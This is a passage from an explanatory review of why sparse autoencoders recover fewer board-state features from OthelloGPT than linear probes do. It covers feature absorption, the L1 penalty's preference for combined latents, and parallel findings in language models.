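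For each latent that was active often enough to analyse, Zhang fitted a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests, to predict when it would be on. The tests used about 700 facts about the board and the moves so far. At the first layer, 35.8% of the latents had a tree with an F1 above 0.99. This share fell at every later layer, reaching 10.2% at the fifth and 6.8% at the sixth. The accuracy of linear probes, by contrast, rose from 79.0% at the first layer to a peak of 98.0% at the fifth, then fell to 96.8%.

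Many of the simple rules resemble those in Huben's experiment. One latent at the first layer was active until someone played on a particular square, so it detected that the square was empty.

Zhang's percentages are shares of latents, whereas Huben's count and coverage are about features. A dictionary of 8,192 latents could have a perfect latent for each of Huben's 180 features using only 2.2% of its latents. The number of latents Zhang analysed also varies between layers, with 617 at the first, 460 at the fifth and 4,108 at the sixth, so the sixth layer has the lowest share of latents with near-perfect rules even though it has the most of them, 280 compared with 221 at the first.

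Only 47 latents in the fifth layer had a near-perfect rule. A 6×6 board has 36 × 3 = 108 board-state features, or 104 without the four for empty central squares, since those squares are never empty. As a rough bound, even if each of the 47 latents detected a different board-state feature, more than half of the features would have no latent that met this standard. The standard is much stricter than Huben's.

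## Why a sparse autoencoder can miss what a probe finds

### The model's units and the researcher's

Linear probes can read almost the whole board from OthelloGPT's residual stream, yet most squares have no SAE latent of their own. Joseph Bloom argued that the SAE need not be missing anything. An SAE trains without labels, so in his words "you don't get to pick the ontology", meaning the basic items in which the model represents the game. A probe shows that a weighted sum of the activations gives a square's state, but that state may not be one of the model's basic items.

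Suppose the model stores the patterns "e3 and e4 are both mine" and "e3 is mine but e4 isn't", but never stores "e3 is mine" by itself. Exactly one of the two patterns holds whenever e3 is mine, and neither holds otherwise. Adding them gives the state of e3, so a linear probe for e3 would work perfectly. An SAE that recovered what the model stores would have a latent for each pattern and none for e3. The only latents Bloom clearly expected were ones that detect whether a move on a given square is legal.

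Huben replied that this possibility interested him because a model might have an alien set of features alongside the familiar set that the SAE missed. He asked what would happen if researchers tried to interpret an artificial general intelligence like that. They would see latents that made sense and have no sign of what was missing.

Two experiments are strong evidence that the board directions are not just a by-product of probing. Nanda and colleagues changed the model's predicted moves by editing its activations along those directions. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested whether the model has a second linear copy of the board. They trained a probe for each square, with 99.4% accuracy, then removed the part of the activations that lay along the probe's directions and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe found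 no second copy. Its accuracy was 33%, no better than picking one of the three states at random.

Neither experiment shows that the model's unit is the single square. If later layers respond to patterns of squares, an edit to e3 would still change the predicted moves, because it changes the patterns that include e3. Bloom's point about units therefore stands, but Huben's worry remains, because it requires only that the board features are in the activations, that they affect the model's predictions and that people understand them. The evidence supports all three.

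### How the L1 penalty rewards combinations

Bloom's second argument applies even if OthelloGPT does store each square separately. He expected the L1 penalty to push an SAE towards latents for "A and B" and "A without B" instead of one for A. In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) had already argued that the penalty may produce latents for common combinations of features.

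Suppose two facts have perpendicular directions, a and b, each of length 1. When both facts hold, the activation vector is a + b. An SAE with one latent for each fact activates both at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. An SAE with an extra latent along (a + b)/√2 can reconstruct the same vector by activating only that latent at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the losses differ only in the penalty, which is lower with the combined latent.

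Combining facts into one latent reduces the sparsity penalty more as the number of facts grows, because the penalty for n facts is n with separate latents and √n with a combined one. For a line of five discs, like the one Huben's latent seemed to detect, the penalties are 5 and 2.24. The size of the dictionary limits how many combinations can have their own latent. The 192 board-state features form about 18,000 possible pairs on different squares, so an SAE has room for combined latents only for combinations that come up often.

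The SAE still needs the latent for a when A holds without B. When both facts hold, this latent has to stay off, because the combined latent already supplies a. Let q be the share of A's cases in which B also holds. In the other cases the latent is on and ranks above every position without A. In the share q it is off and ties with them, and ties count half:

AUROC = (1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

This falls below 0.9 once q exceeds 0.2, so an overlap of just over one case in five would remove A from Huben's count. The latent still has perfect precision, because it is never on without A.

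The same mechanism would produce the high board reconstruction and low coverage that Karvonen and colleagues found. Suppose B holds in half of A's cases. As a detector of A, the latent for a then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which makes its F1 0.67. The combined latent has the same F1, so A's coverage score is only 0.67. Board reconstruction uses both latents as indicators of A because each has perfect precision. One of them is on whenever A holds, so board reconstruction recovers A every time.

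The argument does not explain Huben's original count of 9, because that SAE had tied weights. An encoder that uses the direction a gives a value of 1 for both a and a + b, so no constant bias can separate them. To switch the latent off when B is present, the encoder has to subtract b. The direction a − b gives 1 for a and 0 for a + b, but the decoder still uses a, so the weights must be untied. When Huben untied the weights, his count rose slightly, so either he lost few classifiers to combinations or untying the weights had other benefits that outweighed the loss.

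### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved a version of this argument for features that form a hierarchy, and Bloom was one of the co-authors. In a hierarchy, a child feature never occurs without its parent. "A move on e3 is legal", for example, is a child of "e3 is empty". Call the parent's direction f₁ and the child's f₂. The proof gives the two latents these directions, where δ is a number from 0 to 1:

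| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ. The expected L1 cost of the two latents is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability that parent and child occur together and p₁₀ is the probability that the parent occurs alone. The cost falls as δ rises, so training pushes δ towards 1, where the parent's latent is off whenever the child is present. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. Their proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which exaggerates the saving. With its length fixed, the cost when both features are present is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to √2, the two costs in the example of A and B.

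They also trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data made from four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one feature (the child) could occur only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped activating whenever the child was present. This effect is called feature absorption. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that tying the encoder and decoder weights removes it in such models, and *Broken Latents* explains that absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ.

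Two squares on an Othello board rarely form a strict hierarchy, since neighbouring discs often share a colour but don't have to. Chanin and colleagues tested a looser case in which the child feature occurred with its parent 95% of the time and alone otherwise. The parent's latent then activated at 0.67 when both features were present and at 1 when the parent was alone. This would not lower AUROC, because 0.67 still ranks above zero. Partial absorption would therefore lower Huben's count only if other variation in the activations made weak activations hard to distinguish from none.

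Artificial data can also mislead. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* set out to show that the L1 penalty produces combined latents. A commenter pointed out that the combinations were the natural directions of the data. For example, if two values vary uniformly over a square, the main directions are the diagonals. One of the post's authors agreed that the "true" features of the first dataset weren't the intended ones, so the SAE hadn't really learned combinations of them. Bloom's first objection applies here too, even though the researchers built the data themselves.

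Bloom pointed out that his argument can be tested on OthelloGPT. If it is right, small groups of latents should classify squares well even where single latents don't. He suggested training probes on a few latents at a time, and Huben agreed that someone should. Karvonen and colleagues' board reconstruction is close to this test, and its high scores fit the prediction. A more direct test would check whether a combined latent that includes a square is on in the positions where the square's best latent wrongly stays off. None of the Othello studies discussed so far reports this test.

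### Other explanations for the gap

**Runs of discs in the games.** After talking to Logan Riggs, one of Huben's co-authors on the earlier SAE paper, a commenter suggested that the games might be the cause. If long runs of same-coloured discs are common, representing a run directly may be more efficient than representing each of its squares. The result would then depend little on how the SAE is trained and possibly a lot on the games.

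Andrew Quaisley, who had compared ways of enforcing sparsity, had a similar idea. He expected better results from chess because its rules allow more varied positions. Karvonen and colleagues' chess SAEs scored no higher on coverage than their Othello SAEs, but this is weak evidence against the idea. A particular chess piece occupies a particular square much less often than an Othello disc does, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. None of the repeat experiments varied how strongly neighbouring discs agree in colour.

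Another commenter argued that the last layers mainly need to represent which moves are legal, so the directions for single squares probably become weaker there. An SAE can miss a weak direction because the L1 penalty switches off latents that would contribute little, but a probe can give the weak signal a large weight.

The evidence by layer fits this account. Huben found the largest number of good classifiers at layers 2 and 3, and Hazineh and colleagues' edits worked mainly in the middle layers. Cao and colleagues note that Singh and colleagues found the neurons for the flanking rule concentrated in layers 5 and 6. But these studies didn't measure the strength of the square directions. Even at the best layer, Huben's SAE had good classifiers for only 33 of the 180 features. The shift can explain why SAEs do worse at later layers, but most of the gap between SAEs and probes is already present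 at earlier ones.

SAEs rely on only a few features being present at a time, but in any given position a third of the 192 board-state features are true. This may matter because, in the experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE with too low an L0 mixed correlated features, which improved its reconstruction, and one with too high an L0 also mixed features. The states of neighbouring squares are correlated, and nobody knows the right L0 for OthelloGPT.

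Researchers have tested density more than the other explanations. Quaisley's dimension-reduction SAE had only about 39 latents active above 0.01 on an average input, too few to give each of the 64 true facts its own latent, yet it yielded more good classifiers than his much denser smoothed-L0 SAE. Cao and colleagues tested L0 values up to 400, and coverage stayed well below its maximum throughout. A poor choice of L0 could still have lowered the count in a particular run, but no value tried so far has let an SAE recover as many features as a probe.

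**Structure shared between squares.** The 192 features are also not 192 unrelated items. They combine 64 squares with three states, and Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that exploits this. It learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state, along with a linear map that turns the residual stream into a matrix B. The score for a square s in state c is

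score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f꜀

With 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, the probe reached 99% accuracy using 58% as many parameters as separate linear probes. Compressing the separate probes to the same size with a standard method that ignores squares and states gave only 85% accuracy. The learned vectors also reflect the layout of the board, since about 60% of the vectors closest to a typical square's vector belonged to squares that touch it.

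An SAE's dictionary is a flat list of directions, with no way to combine a square with a state. If the model represents neighbouring squares along overlapping directions, a latent for one square may also respond to its neighbours and so classify poorly, but this is a conjecture. Lee and colleagues ask whether some SAE latents correspond to interactions between components such as square and colour, but they don't answer this or claim that OthelloGPT itself works this way. Cao and colleagues trained the same kind of probe and got 99.20% accuracy, against 99.37% for ordinary linear probes. They cite Huben's report and score SAEs in the same paper, but they don't test whether shared structure causes the low coverage.

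### The same gap in language models

The closest parallel in language models comes from Chanin and colleagues' experiments on spelling. They trained linear probes to read a word's first letter, which is easy to label, from the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. They then paired each of the 26 probes with the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest, using Gemma Scope, a large public set of SAEs. No SAE matched the probes' F1 scores. SAEs with few active latents tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, as expected from the L1 argument.

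One latent, for example, detected words beginning with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". A latent specific to "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, but it was about five times as active as the main latent usually was, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching off the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the S direction from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. Nobody has reported a check like this for squares in OthelloGPT.

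Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They cite the Othello work of Li and colleagues and of Karvonen and colleagues but not Huben's report, so they reached their similar result independently. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs on language models, includes a measure of absorption.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better on SAE latents than on raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly on Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes combined the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from five standard methods and then from those five plus SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks,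 but including them slightly lowered average test performance. Including them brought no average gain when training examples were scarce or one class was rare.

This is a different question from Huben's, because a probe on 128 latents can succeed even if no single latent matches the concept. One of the cases does concern a single latent, which identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC was only 0.64 on French translations, where it didn't respond to the phrase at all. Someone who labelled it "living rooms" from English examples would have missed that limit. Kantamneni and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues but not Huben's report, and they call for similar tests on board-game models, where researchers know the features in advance.

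Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training, and found that SAEs did worse than linear probes. The team then made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. One member later said the decision was also based on other failed applications and on known problems with SAEs, including absorption and missing features.

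In all these language-model studies, as in OthelloGPT, researchers chose the concepts, so Bloom's objection about units still applies. It doesn't apply to the synthetic experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where the activations were built from known features. The SAEs there explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. Synthetic features may differ from those a trained model learns, but the experiment shows that an SAE can miss most of the units even when they are known. In the paper's tests on real activations, SAEs with directions or activation patterns fixed at random values produced latents that scored as high on interpretability as those of fully trained SAEs.
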